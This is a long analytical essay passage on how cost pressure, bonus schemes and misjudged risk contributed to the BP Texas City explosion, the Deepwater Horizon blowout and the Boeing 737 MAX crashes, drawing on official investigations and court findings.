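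The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Amoco and BP then repeatedly passed up chances to do this. In 1991 Amoco's planners proposed getting rid of the stacks, but the next year they included no separate funding for the work in the ten-year plan because regulators seemed unlikely to require it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992. Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in a settlement and never came back to check. In 1993 Amoco considered replacing all the stacks as part of a $400 million project and decided against it. In 1997 it replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment, again without a flare. BP managers later described this as a "replacement in kind" that did not trigger the standard, but the standard contained no such exemption.

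BP had its own chance to connect the drum to a flare in 2002, when it was building one for a neighbouring unit. The engineers asked whether to make the pipe big enough for both units or save $150,000 with a smaller one. The refinery manager, who was under financial pressure and unsure what future regulations would require, told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases." Later that year, another project team considered connecting the drum to a flare to reduce benzene emissions. The team rejected the idea because there was no up-to-date study of the unit's relief valves. Budget cuts had delayed that study by at least a year. As the project's estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers cut it back to what the benzene rules required.

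Some of these refusals are easier to defend than others. If the $400 million project's only benefit had been to prevent one accident costing the company $1.5 billion, it would have had to reduce the chance of that accident by about 27 percentage points to pay for itself. This ignores interest and the value of the new sewers the project would have bought for every process unit. Turning it down may well have been right by the company's own reckoning. By the same calculation, the larger pipe would have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of the accident by 0.01 percentage points. Connecting the second unit would have cost more than the pipe alone, and the drum was too small for a large release of liquid. But even a $15 million job would have needed to reduce the chance by only one percentage point.

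The manager in 2002 could not have known how much the accident would cost. However, the investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever analysed whether the drum was safe. The refinery's hazard reviews had not considered that an overfilled tower might send liquid out of the stack, and the oil industry's guide to relief systems did not cover overfilling either. So the manager may have thought of the flare mainly as a way to satisfy environmental rules rather than as protection against an explosion, in which case the mistake began before anyone discussed the price.

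### A decade of cuts

The condition of the rest of the refinery is easier to link to spending. In 2002, BP commissioned the consultants A.T. Kearney to find out why the refinery had deteriorated. Most of the figures below come from their review, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board published them along with later budget documents.

| Spending at Texas City | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | 1992–1999 | −52% |
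| Total maintenance | 1992–1999 | −41% |
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | −84% |
| Capital for safety, health, environment and safe operation | 1992–2002 | −78% |
| Capital to keep the plant running safely and legally | 1998–1999 | −45% |
| Total maintenance | 2003–2004 | +33% |

Most of the decline in spending happened under Amoco. Its size also depends on the starting year, so if Amoco was building a lot in 1992, the 84% fall in capital spending overstates the neglect. The fall in maintenance spending is stronger evidence of neglect, because an ageing refinery usually needs more maintenance.

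In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of reducing cash costs by at least 25% from their 1998 level by 2001. The head of one BP refinery thought this was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut. Texas City reduced its fixed cash costs by 23% in the first year. It cut training courses, fire drills, safety committee meetings, inspection staff and planned maintenance shutdowns. Capital spending for safe and legal operation fell by 45%, or $33 million, which implies a drop from about $73 million to $40 million.

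In 2002 a new director of BP's Houston-area sites found Texas City's infrastructure and equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study found more than 80 releases of flammable hydrocarbons in two years, warned of a possible major accident and recommended $235 million of extra maintenance spending. Consultants from A.T. Kearney then concluded that the refinery's problems were "clearly linked" to a decade of reduced maintenance. In October 2002, BP's head of refining warned refinery managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode" and told them to curb spending. The manager responsible for the part of the refinery that later exploded said that safety should not suffer, but told supervisors to save money by, among other things, not booking new training courses.

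Even spending the full $235 million might not have prevented the explosion. Most of it was for storage tanks, docks and utilities. The study also found problems in the process units, where the refining takes place, but requested no specific sum to fix them. It recommended a further study of what the units needed, which nobody carried out.

BP increased total maintenance spending by a third in 2003–2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. In 2003 an inspector had recommended examining the pipework, but no one had done so. When workers did find thinning pipe during a shutdown, the refinery restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. BP's own investigators concluded that people at the site had learned to "justify putting off repairs to the future."

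A plant in the capability trap would behave like this, with costs rising because of maintenance it had skipped earlier. Without a yearly split between repairs and prevention, it is hard to be sure that this happened at Texas City, but it would help explain why the site combined high maintenance spending with unreliable equipment. Solomon Associates, which compares refineries' performance, found that Texas City was spending more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity. In 2004 it also ranked 79th of 82 US refineries for the share of time its equipment was available for use. Managers looking only at the cost figure could reasonably suspect waste, and in July 2004 they adopted a goal of closing the 25% gap with other refineries. If the site was spending more because it was in worse condition, cutting maintenance to the average would have made the problem worse. The Baker panel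 added that the refineries with the most reliable equipment are often not the biggest spenders, so a high maintenance budget doesn't show that a plant is safe.

In late 2004 BP executives issued a "challenge" to cut refinery capital budgets by another 25% for 2005. The head of Texas City argued that this was too deep and got less than half of it restored, leaving a cut of more than 12.5%. The refinery had just made over $1 billion in profit, the most of any in the company, in a year when accidents there killed three workers. The 2005 budget was less than three months old when the explosion happened, so the cut can't have done much to cause it, but it is evidence of how executives treated a site they had good reason to worry about.

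### What the bonuses rewarded

Under the refinery's bonus plan, cost measures made up 50% of the bonus and safety made up 10%. In 2003–2004 the plan's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries. Managers' personal performance contracts covered injuries, deaths and vehicle accidents, but not process safety. The refinery's process safety staff tracked overdue inspections, valve tests and unfinished safety actions, but nobody's bonus depended on these figures.

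One of those figures had once counted toward bonuses. The refinery kept lists of "action items", repairs and other changes that safety reviews had called for, and tracked how many it completed on time. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The refinery's process safety manager told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the rate had fallen since the company removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict such a fall, and the manager was close to the work. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison at one site. The breakdowns of 2004 may also have left staff less time for the action items, so the bonus change might explain only part of the fall.

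The refinery was doing very well on injury rates, the measure that BP rewarded. Its rate was about a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 its managers reported their best rate ever. Meanwhile, leaks and other releases of material from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By August 2004, the site's process safety losses for the year had reached $136 million, more than 90% of the total for all BP's refineries. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery praised supervisors for safety work that had persuaded BP's head of refining to raise their bonus scores.

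### Warnings in early 2005

In late 2004 the head of the refinery also commissioned the Telos Group, consultants in safety culture, to find out the "brutal facts" about the site. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and reported in January 2005. Employees said managers rewarded production and keeping to budget before anything else. They blamed accidents mainly on production pressure, lack of time and understaffing. The consultants found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people who worked closest to the equipment.

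The refinery's managers asked Telos what made safety so difficult there. The consultants replied that managers controlled individual safety more closely because it counted for or against them while they were in the job, whereas the harm from poor maintenance might come "on someone else's watch." They also said they had never seen an organisation change its leaders so often in so short a time. According to the Baker panel, the refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003.

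Telos finished its survey before the explosion, so knowledge of it can't have influenced the answers. But employees don't always know how much their company spends. The panel later met workers at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, who believed that the company had slashed their maintenance budget, although documents indicated that it had grown since 2002. Texas City's financial accounts largely support what the workers there said about past cuts. The survey is most useful for its evidence about managers' incentives, which the accounts don't cover.

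In February 2005 the refinery's health and safety manager wrote in an email that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening." A safety plan dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. That prediction is less remarkable given the refinery's record of 23 deaths in 30 years. At that rate, and treating each death as independent, the chance of at least one death is about 54% in 12 months and 68% in 18. The true figures would be lower because some accidents killed several people. The February email is stronger evidence that people on site feared a catastrophe and not just another fatal fall.

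In February the refinery's managers briefed the executives in charge of BP's refining business on the Telos findings, the unfinished safety actions and the effects of the budget cut. The managers asked for another $41 million, but only for the 2006 budget.

### The disagreement over intent

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure from BP's executives had "impaired process safety performance at Texas City." The Baker panel agreed that some of BP's refineries had received too little money for years, but said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. Some news reports made this sound more favorable to BP. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007), for example, reported that the panel had found no evidence that BP intentionally scrimped on safety to cut costs.

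The panel could hardly have settled the matter either way, because it did not have the refineries' detailed budget requests and could not check which ones BP had turned down. BP's budgets also had no separate category for safety, and most of the people who had run the refineries between 2000 and 2004 had moved on. BP's head of refining told the Baker panel that he had never seen the company fail to fund a fix for a known safety problem, but he also admitted that some refineries had been underfunded. The panel asked whether plant managers had failed to see the need for more money, had asked for less because they thought their bosses wanted that, or had expected rewards for cutting costs. It could not say. (BP paid for the panel, but the federal agency's chair, Carolyn Merritt, in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, described its work as independent and credible.)

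In December 2005, CBS News reported, BP's own investigators blamed managers at the refinery for tolerating risks and failing to make safety a priority, but said that nobody had "consciously or intentionally" put others in danger. In 2006, BP's chief executive, John Browne, gave staff a different explanation for the underfunding. He said that the refineries had got used to making do in lean years, and that a business that goes without something for long enough stops noticing that it is missing. The panel broadly agreed with him.

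The two official findings are compatible because the federal investigators described the effects of the cuts, while the panel declined to judge the intent behind them. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 "willful" violations and BP paid a $21 million fine. This doesn't settle the question of intent, because a willful violation in law can involve either intentional disregard of the rules or plain indifference to them.

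Investigators saw documents showing that the head of the refinery had asked executives to restore capital for safety and maintenance in the 2005 budget, and had got back less than half of what was cut. This weakens BP's account, because it is hard to put all the blame on local managers for failing to ask. But none of the published documents shows an executive who understood the danger of the blowdown stack and refused to pay for a flare. The closest is the refinery manager's email about the smaller pipe, which shows that cost affected the decision but not that he knew the risk.

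### Which explanations fit

The evidence best fits short-termism and a failure to perceive the risk, each making the other worse. BP's vice president for refining safety said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because the injury rate had improved. If that is accurate, they did less because they relied on the wrong measure. The 2004 risk report to BP's chief executive described real progress on safety but omitted the year's three major accidents and three deaths at the refinery.

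Managers received repeated reports about the refinery's condition from 2002 onward, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Meanwhile, the bonus plan still rewarded low costs and few injuries. Spending rose, but it went largely to breakdowns and to tanks, docks and utilities, and executives then asked for another 25% cut. After a fire and other incidents at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, a company task force had blamed too much focus on short-term costs. It wrote that cost pressure had discouraged staff from asking the right questions and that "eventually staff stopped asking." The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that many BP managers, including executives, knew little about what the company had learned at Grangemouth.

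The short-termism at Texas City came mostly from inside the company, through annual targets and frequent changes of manager. The investigators published little about pressure from investors, so the case isn't evidence for or against signal-jamming.

The fact that others bore some of the harm also played a part. In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA recorded ten deaths at the refinery and collected $77,860 in fines. Amoco's planners dropped separate funding for flares when they decided that regulators wouldn't insist on them, and BP trimmed its 2002 project to match the benzene rules. Both decisions are what we would expect from a company that protects outsiders and workers only as far as the law requires. But BP itself bore the $136 million of losses in 2004, so even a company that cared only about itself should have wanted a refinery that broke down less.

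Turning down the $400 million project may have been a reasonable choice that turned out badly, and the comparison with other refineries gave managers an honest reason to think they were overspending. It is difficult to see the whole pattern that way, because nobody seems to have estimated the risk before making the larger decisions. BP did not formally review how its budget cuts would affect safety, and its consultants found that managers had based each year's cuts on the previous year's spending and not on what the refinery needed.

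One case can't show how often this kind of neglect ends in disaster. The Baker panel found serious process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, but the four besides Texas City had no comparable explosion. Comparing Texas City with the refinery whose head resisted the 1999 cut might have revealed more about what the money bought, but neither group published such a comparison.

BP accepted all the panel's recommendations, including five years of independent monitoring, according to The Independent's *BP*. The company also planned to raise spending on maintenance, inspections and training at its US refineries from $1.2 billion in 2005 to an average of $1.7 billion a year from 2007 to 2010. In 2010, its Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

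President Trump has repeatedly proposed eliminating the Chemical Safety Board's funding. OPB (2026), the Oregon public broadcaster, reported in May 2026 that he had done so for the sixth time, that the agency had $14 million to last until the end of September, and that Republicans in Congress wanted to keep it open but cut its funding by more than 40%. In January, Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* noted that Congress had granted none of the previous five requests to close the agency.

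## Deepwater Horizon: decisions that saved time and money

Managers at Texas City put off repairs for years, whereas most of the decisions that mattered on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, were made in about two weeks. BP was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo, 49 miles off Louisiana in water almost a mile deep. BP had designed the well and directed the work, Transocean supplied the rig and crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. On the night of 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. More than four million barrels of oil then escaped into the Gulf, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up to investigate.

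### Closing off a deepwater well

Oil and gas deep underground are under high pressure. While drilling, a crew keeps the hole full of a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds the oil and gas back. If the mud is too light, oil and gas push into the well, which drillers call a kick. If it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and leaks away.

The crew lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement down the inside of it. The cement comes out at the bottom and fills the gap between the steel and the rock. Before the rig can remove the mud and leave, someone has to check that the cement has sealed off the oil. In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to zero. If the pressure climbs again, something is leaking in. The last barrier is the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed. One of its valves, the blind shear ram, can cut through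 the drill pipe and close the well.

The Commission's *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (2011) explains how all these barriers failed at Macondo. On 9 April the mud cracked the rock and began leaking away. BP's engineers stopped drilling about 1,800 feet short of their target and planned a small, light cement job that would not crack the rock again. The cement didn't seal the well, and the pressure test on 20 April showed this. The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe three times, and it rose again each time, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. They repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow, and accepted that result without explaining the first one.

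At 8:02 p.m. the crew began replacing the remaining mud with seawater, which is much lighter. From about 9 p.m. the instruments showed signs of a kick, but the crew seems to have recognised it only when mud sprayed onto the rig floor about 40 minutes later. By then gas had passed the blowout preventer. The first explosion came at about 9:49 p.m., and the preventer never sealed the well.

### The Commission's nine decisions

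The Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk of a blowout. It judged that all nine had a less risky alternative and that seven of the decisions saved time.

| Decision | Less risky alternative | Saved time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only six centralizers | Wait for more of the preferred design | Yes | BP onshore |
| Pump cement before the last stability test was finished | Wait for the result or redesign the cement | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps BP, onshore |
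| Skip the cement evaluation log | Run it | Yes | BP onshore |
| Make spacer fluid from leftover material | Use a tested spacer | Yes | BP onshore |
| Remove mud from the riser before setting the upper cement plug | Set the plug first | Unclear | BP onshore |
| Set that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Set it higher up, in mud | Unclear | BP onshore, with the regulator's approval |
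| Add no other barriers before leaving the well | Install a mechanical plug | Yes | BP onshore |
| Carry on after the odd pressure test | Investigate further | Yes | BP, perhaps Transocean, on the rig |
| Bypass the measuring tanks and do other jobs while removing mud | Send the returning fluid through the tanks | Yes | Transocean, perhaps BP, on the rig |

Centralizers hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP's original design called for at least 16, but the supplier had only six of the type BP preferred. On 15 April a Halliburton engineer's computer model showed that six were too few, and a BP manager had 15 more flown to the rig. John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected that these had loose parts that could snag and that they would take ten hours to install. BP used only the original six, and one of its engineers wrote that they would "probably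 be fine." Guide's worry about snagging was a legitimate engineering concern, and the Commission could not establish that the missing centralizers caused the cement to fail. But nobody seems to have compared the risks systematically, and BP later said that the 15 may have been the right type.

There is stronger evidence that the cement itself was flawed. Halliburton had mixed it with nitrogen bubbles to make it lighter, and an unstable foam can set full of holes. Two tests in February and one in April indicated that the foam was unstable. Halliburton sent BP one of the February results, attached to an email that did not mention the problem, and there is no evidence that anyone at BP looked at it. Halliburton started a final 48-hour test at about 2 a.m. on 18 April and finished pumping the cement at 12:40 a.m. on the 20th, before the test could have ended. Waiting for the result would have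 taken only hours, but it might not have helped, because the result arguably showed that the foam was stable. Redesigning the cement after the earlier failed tests would have been safer but would have taken longer.

A cement evaluation log uses sound to look for gaps in the cement around the casing. Technicians were on the rig to run one, but BP sent them home on the morning of 20 April because no fluid had leaked into the rock during the cement job. Many companies leave this check until later. It also cannot examine the cement inside the bottom of the casing, so it might have missed part of the fault. Even so, BP's investigators agreed that the team should have run the log or found another way to check the cement.

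Spacer is a fluid that keeps mud and seawater apart. To save on waste disposal, BP had the crew make it from two leftover batches of thick material meant for plugging cracks in rock. Once the mixture had been down the well, BP could legally dump it at sea instead of bringing it ashore as hazardous waste. Nobody at BP or on the rig had used such a mixture as a spacer before. It may have clogged the pipe the crew used for the second pressure test, producing a reassuring result and hiding the most important warning of the day.

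The Commission was most troubled by the order of the final steps. BP planned to replace the mud in the riser (the pipe connecting the well to the rig) and in the top 3,300 feet of the well before setting a second cement plug. This left the cement at the bottom as the only physical barrier in the well while the blowout preventer was open. BP wanted the plug that deep to leave room for installing a locking device, though its own specialist had recommended about 1,300 feet. BP changed the plan repeatedly in the last eight days without any formal risk review, and the federal regulator approved the deep plug in less than 90 minutes. This may have been the worst decision, but cost-cutting is a poor explanation for it because the Commission could not tell whether this part of the plan saved any time.

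### Days of pressure and divided knowledge

BP did not underfund Macondo. It had planned to spend $96 million and had already spent more than $142 million, according to the Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). The well was at least 38 days late, and BP had asked its partners for more money three times. The rig alone cost $533,495 a day. Howell (2010), reporting for Greenwire, put the cost of the whole project at about $1.5 million a day.

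BP had years to reverse the cuts at Texas City, but the Macondo team was making choices, often by email, that each saved a few hours while the rig's bill kept rising. More money for maintenance would not have helped much with most of those choices, but requiring someone outside the team to approve late changes might have. BP required such a review while engineers were planning a well, but mostly dropped the requirement once drilling began. The team's list of possible problems covered only their effects on time and cost, not on safety.

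Dividing the work among three companies made the danger harder to see. BP did not tell Halliburton how many centralizers it had used. BP and Halliburton engineers knew the cement job was difficult, but mostly did not tell the crew who would test it. Four months earlier, gas had entered the riser on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after a similar pressure test seemed to go well. That crew closed the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation about this near miss and sent advice to some of its North Sea rigs, but neither reached the Deepwater Horizon.

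There were also similarities to Texas City. BP's senior drilling staff could earn annual bonuses of more than $100,000, based partly on how quickly and cheaply they drilled. Guide's supervisor praised him in 2009 for championing an "every dollar counts" culture. An internal BP review of its Gulf operations in 2008 had found that engineers and operating staff did not fully understand the risks of major accidents. BP was introducing better risk assessments in 2010, but they were not yet in place at Macondo.

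### The overdue blowout preventer

The maintenance of the blowout preventer is the closest parallel to Texas City. Federal rules required workers to take it apart and inspect it every three to five years, but its main components had last been certified in December 2000. BP's auditors reported in September 2009 that several parts were overdue, and BP managers discussed the problem by email, but the work had still not been done by April 2010. A government inspector visited the rig that month and missed the problem.

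Transocean defended this as "condition-based maintenance", in which staff monitor the equipment and repair it when it shows wear. The chief counsel's team thought this approach was misguided for such important equipment. Transocean's records were also poor evidence of the equipment's condition. The company destroyed test records after each well, and the rig's new maintenance software produced duplicate jobs and jobs meant for other rigs.

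A full inspection could take 90 days or longer. At the rig's daily rate, 90 days would have meant about $48 million in lost rent, and the contract let BP stop paying once certain repairs had taken 24 hours in a month. Guide said the rig had not gone into dry dock because Transocean insisted on being paid while it was there. A Transocean manager said the company would have made any necessary repairs whatever the cost. The rig had never been in dry dock in its nine years, though Transocean had scheduled a visit for 2011.

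The same BP audit found 390 overdue maintenance jobs across the rig, which BP estimated would take 3,545 hours. Some of the jobs were errors or duplicates, so the figure overstates the backlog. By the end of March 2010 the crew had finished 63 of the 70 items that BP was tracking. Apart from the preventer, the chief counsel's team found no reason to blame maintenance for the blowout.

It is also uncertain how much the overdue work on the preventer mattered. Tests after the accident found a weak battery in one of its two control units and a faulty valve in the other. The manufacturer recommended new batteries every year, but one unit had apparently gone two and a half years without them, according to Transocean's records. But in 2014 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the shear ram probably closed that night. The drill pipe had buckled under pressure, and the blades punctured it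 without sealing the well. If that is right, a fully certified preventer of the same design might have failed too. The neglect is therefore stronger evidence of how the companies treated a safety device than of what caused the spill.

### A good safety record

Some of the executives on the rig that day had come to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. BP put safety first on its managers' evaluation forms but measured it mainly by injuries, as it had at Texas City. The forms would not have shown whether a manager's decisions had made a blowout more likely.

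Transocean's bonus plan had the same weakness. In 2011 the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, despite the deaths, and paid its executives bonuses partly on that basis. The formula used the rate and potential severity of incidents across the whole fleet, so one catastrophe could not outweigh an otherwise good year. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

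### Did anyone choose money over safety?

On 8 November 2010 the Commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, told a public hearing that his team had found no case of someone making "a conscious decision to favor dollars over safety", as UPI (2010) reported. He later complained that journalists had drawn overly broad conclusions from this, according to Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010). Less than a month after the hearing, the Commission's staff said that "production trumped safety" at Macondo. The environmental group NRDC welcomed the phrase in *BP Oil Spill Commission Staff* (2010).

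The Commission's final wording was more careful. It wrote that, "whether purposeful or not," many of the decisions that increased the risk clearly saved the companies time and money. In a footnote, the Commission added that it could not say whether anyone had knowingly chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. Bartlit's own report called it reasonable to infer that the delays and overspending had affected decisions, consciously or unconsciously. Almost everyone his team interviewed denied this, but they had obvious reasons to.

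Seven of the nine decisions saved time, and KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame For BP Oil Rig Explosion* quotes the Commission's co-chair, William Reilly, as saying that this pattern persuaded its members that the problem was large. The pattern does not prove that the team was trying to save time. Almost every precaution on a rig takes time, so a list of skipped precautions will consist mostly of time-savers whatever the reason for skipping them. The Commission also chose the nine as examples of decisions that increased risk, and did not count the occasions when the team took the slower or more expensive option, such as ending the well early to protect the rock. A fairer test would be whether the team skipped slow precautions more often than quick ones, but nobody has published that comparison.

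After a trial, federal judge Carl Barbier reached a harsher conclusion. He had sworn testimony, while the Commission had no power to compel witnesses. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) held that BP's gross negligence and willful misconduct had caused the spill. Barbier found that BP had consciously disregarded known risks, and he described some of its drilling decisions as profit-driven. vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update* gives BP's share of the fault as 67% and Transocean's as 30%, leaving 3% for Halliburton. BP asked for changes to the ruling or a new trial, and the court refused in November 2014.

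The ruling doesn't directly contradict Bartlit, because a person can be reckless about a danger without ever weighing it against money. But the ruling makes it hard to call BP's conduct, at least as a whole, a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

A failure to perceive the risk seems to best explain the decisions of the people on the rig. Their own safety gave them a strong reason to stop if they thought the well was about to explode, and some of those who misread the signs died. The evidence on the engineers in Houston fits a mixture of time pressure and poor understanding. They knew about many of the individual problems, but no one was responsible for assessing them together.

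### A $65 billion loss and a $75 million cap

By 2018 BP put the total cost of the disaster, including cleanup, compensation and penalties, at about $65 billion. The court's ruling exposed BP to as much as $18 billion in penalties under the Clean Water Act, according to JD Supra. BP later settled that part for $5.5 billion.

When the well blew out, US law capped a company's liability for economic and environmental damages from an offshore spill at $75 million. The cap did not cover cleanup costs, and it did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP waived the cap within weeks, so it did little to reduce what BP paid, but it could have affected earlier decisions if managers expected it to hold. The cap probably mattered more to smaller drillers, because it weakens their incentive to be careful in the same way that having few assets does. Transocean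 had another kind of protection, because BP had agreed in their contract to cover pollution claims from the well.

BP could have foreseen a very expensive blowout, though perhaps not one costing $65 billion. In 1979 the Ixtoc I well blew out in Mexican waters in the Gulf and leaked about three million barrels of oil over more than nine months. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989 cost Exxon billions of dollars. The ten hours needed to install the extra centralizers would have cost about $222,000 in rig rent. For a manager who imagined a $1 billion disaster, the delay would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of one by 1 in 4,500. For a $65 billion disaster, a reduction of 1 in 290,000 would have been enough. An accurate idea of the loss would have made the choice much easier, if the extra centralizers really made the well safer.

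The oil industry responded that such accidents are extremely rare. Jack Gerard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, told NPR that companies had drilled more than 42,000 wells in the Gulf over 65 years and that this was the first accident of its size. One $65 billion disaster in 42,000 wells averages about $1.5 million per well, roughly the cost of a day's work at Macondo. So on an average well, a company might reasonably refuse precautions that would delay it by several days if their only benefit were preventing a disaster like this one.

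But most of the 42,000 wells were in shallower water than Macondo, and BP's engineers knew that Macondo had fragile rock, a difficult cement job and a history of kicks, including one on 8 March. The industry's record of mostly avoiding such disasters is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a well with so many known problems.

### Offshore rules by 2026

Offshore rules are tighter than they were in 2010, when the government did not require a negative pressure test. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026) traces the changes since then. The Obama administration issued stricter rules for blowout preventers and well design in 2016. The first Trump administration relaxed some of them in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened several again in 2023.

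In February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed loosening the rules again, though only modestly (*Federal Register*, 2026). Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer, and would send the government less paperwork. The government estimates that the industry would save about $434,000 over ten years, less than one day's rent for the Deepwater Horizon.

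Other changes could matter more. After the spill, the government split leasing and safety enforcement between two agencies, because the old regulator had a financial reason to promote drilling. The Interior Department merged the two agencies back together in July 2026 (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). In August it proposed easing the rules for Arctic drilling, its second attempt (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The proposal would let companies drill without a standby rig ready to dig a relief well after a blowout (Alaska News, 2026, *Arctic drilling rule would make relief rig optional*).

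## The Boeing 737 MAX: design, training and production pressure

Boeing spent more than five years on the 737 MAX, whereas the team drilling the Macondo well made most of its worst decisions in about two weeks. The most important safeguard the plane lacked would have needed no new equipment. But Boeing had promised airlines that their pilots could switch to the MAX without expensive retraining, so any safety feature that threatened that promise looked costly.

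Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews. Their language is often harsh; they wrote that Boeing and its regulator "gambled with the public's safety". The internal documents they quote are stronger evidence than their conclusions.

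### Larger engines on an old aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, which promised airlines fuel savings of up to 15%. The next month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business told employees that Boeing would probably respond with a completely new small plane. Then American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August 2011 Boeing had decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. An industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

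The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground. The engines on the previous version cleared the runway by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust at a high angle of attack pushed the nose up further. In one manoeuvre that regulators require, test pilots also felt the control column go slack when it should have resisted smoothly.

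Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it used software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor on the side of the plane showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

The first version of MCAS activated only at high speeds, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Its engineers did not repeat their analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed.

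### Two crashes in five months

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew learned little from this near miss.

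The same plane took off the following day as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times. Each time the pilots corrected it, the software pushed the nose down again because the sensor was still giving a false reading. The plane crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

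Some commentators blamed the pilots, and the crew on 28 October did show that pilots could save the plane. But that crew had help from a third pilot, and both pilots of flight 610 had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours.

In December 2018, between the two crashes, FAA staff calculated that without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Officials said they lacked the data to justify grounding the planes. They may also have thought the risk was small over the few months a fix would take, since the estimate covered many years of flying by a much larger fleet.

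### The safeguards Boeing left out

Boeing's worst omission was letting MCAS rely on one angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor. In December 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures." The following June another employee asked what would happen if the reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls. The MAX already carried a second sensor, so Boeing saved no money on equipment by using only one. Extra software and testing would have cost money, but the Committee's account suggests that senior managers never weighed that cost. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016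 redesign but told investigators that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Cost played a clearer part in Boeing's refusal to install synthetic airspeed, a system that calculates the plane's speed so that pilots can check the measured speed against it. The 787 already had the system, and in 2013 an engineer proposed it for the MAX. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have required simulator training. Synthetic airspeed was not designed to stop MCAS, but it might have helped the pilots work out which instruments to trust.

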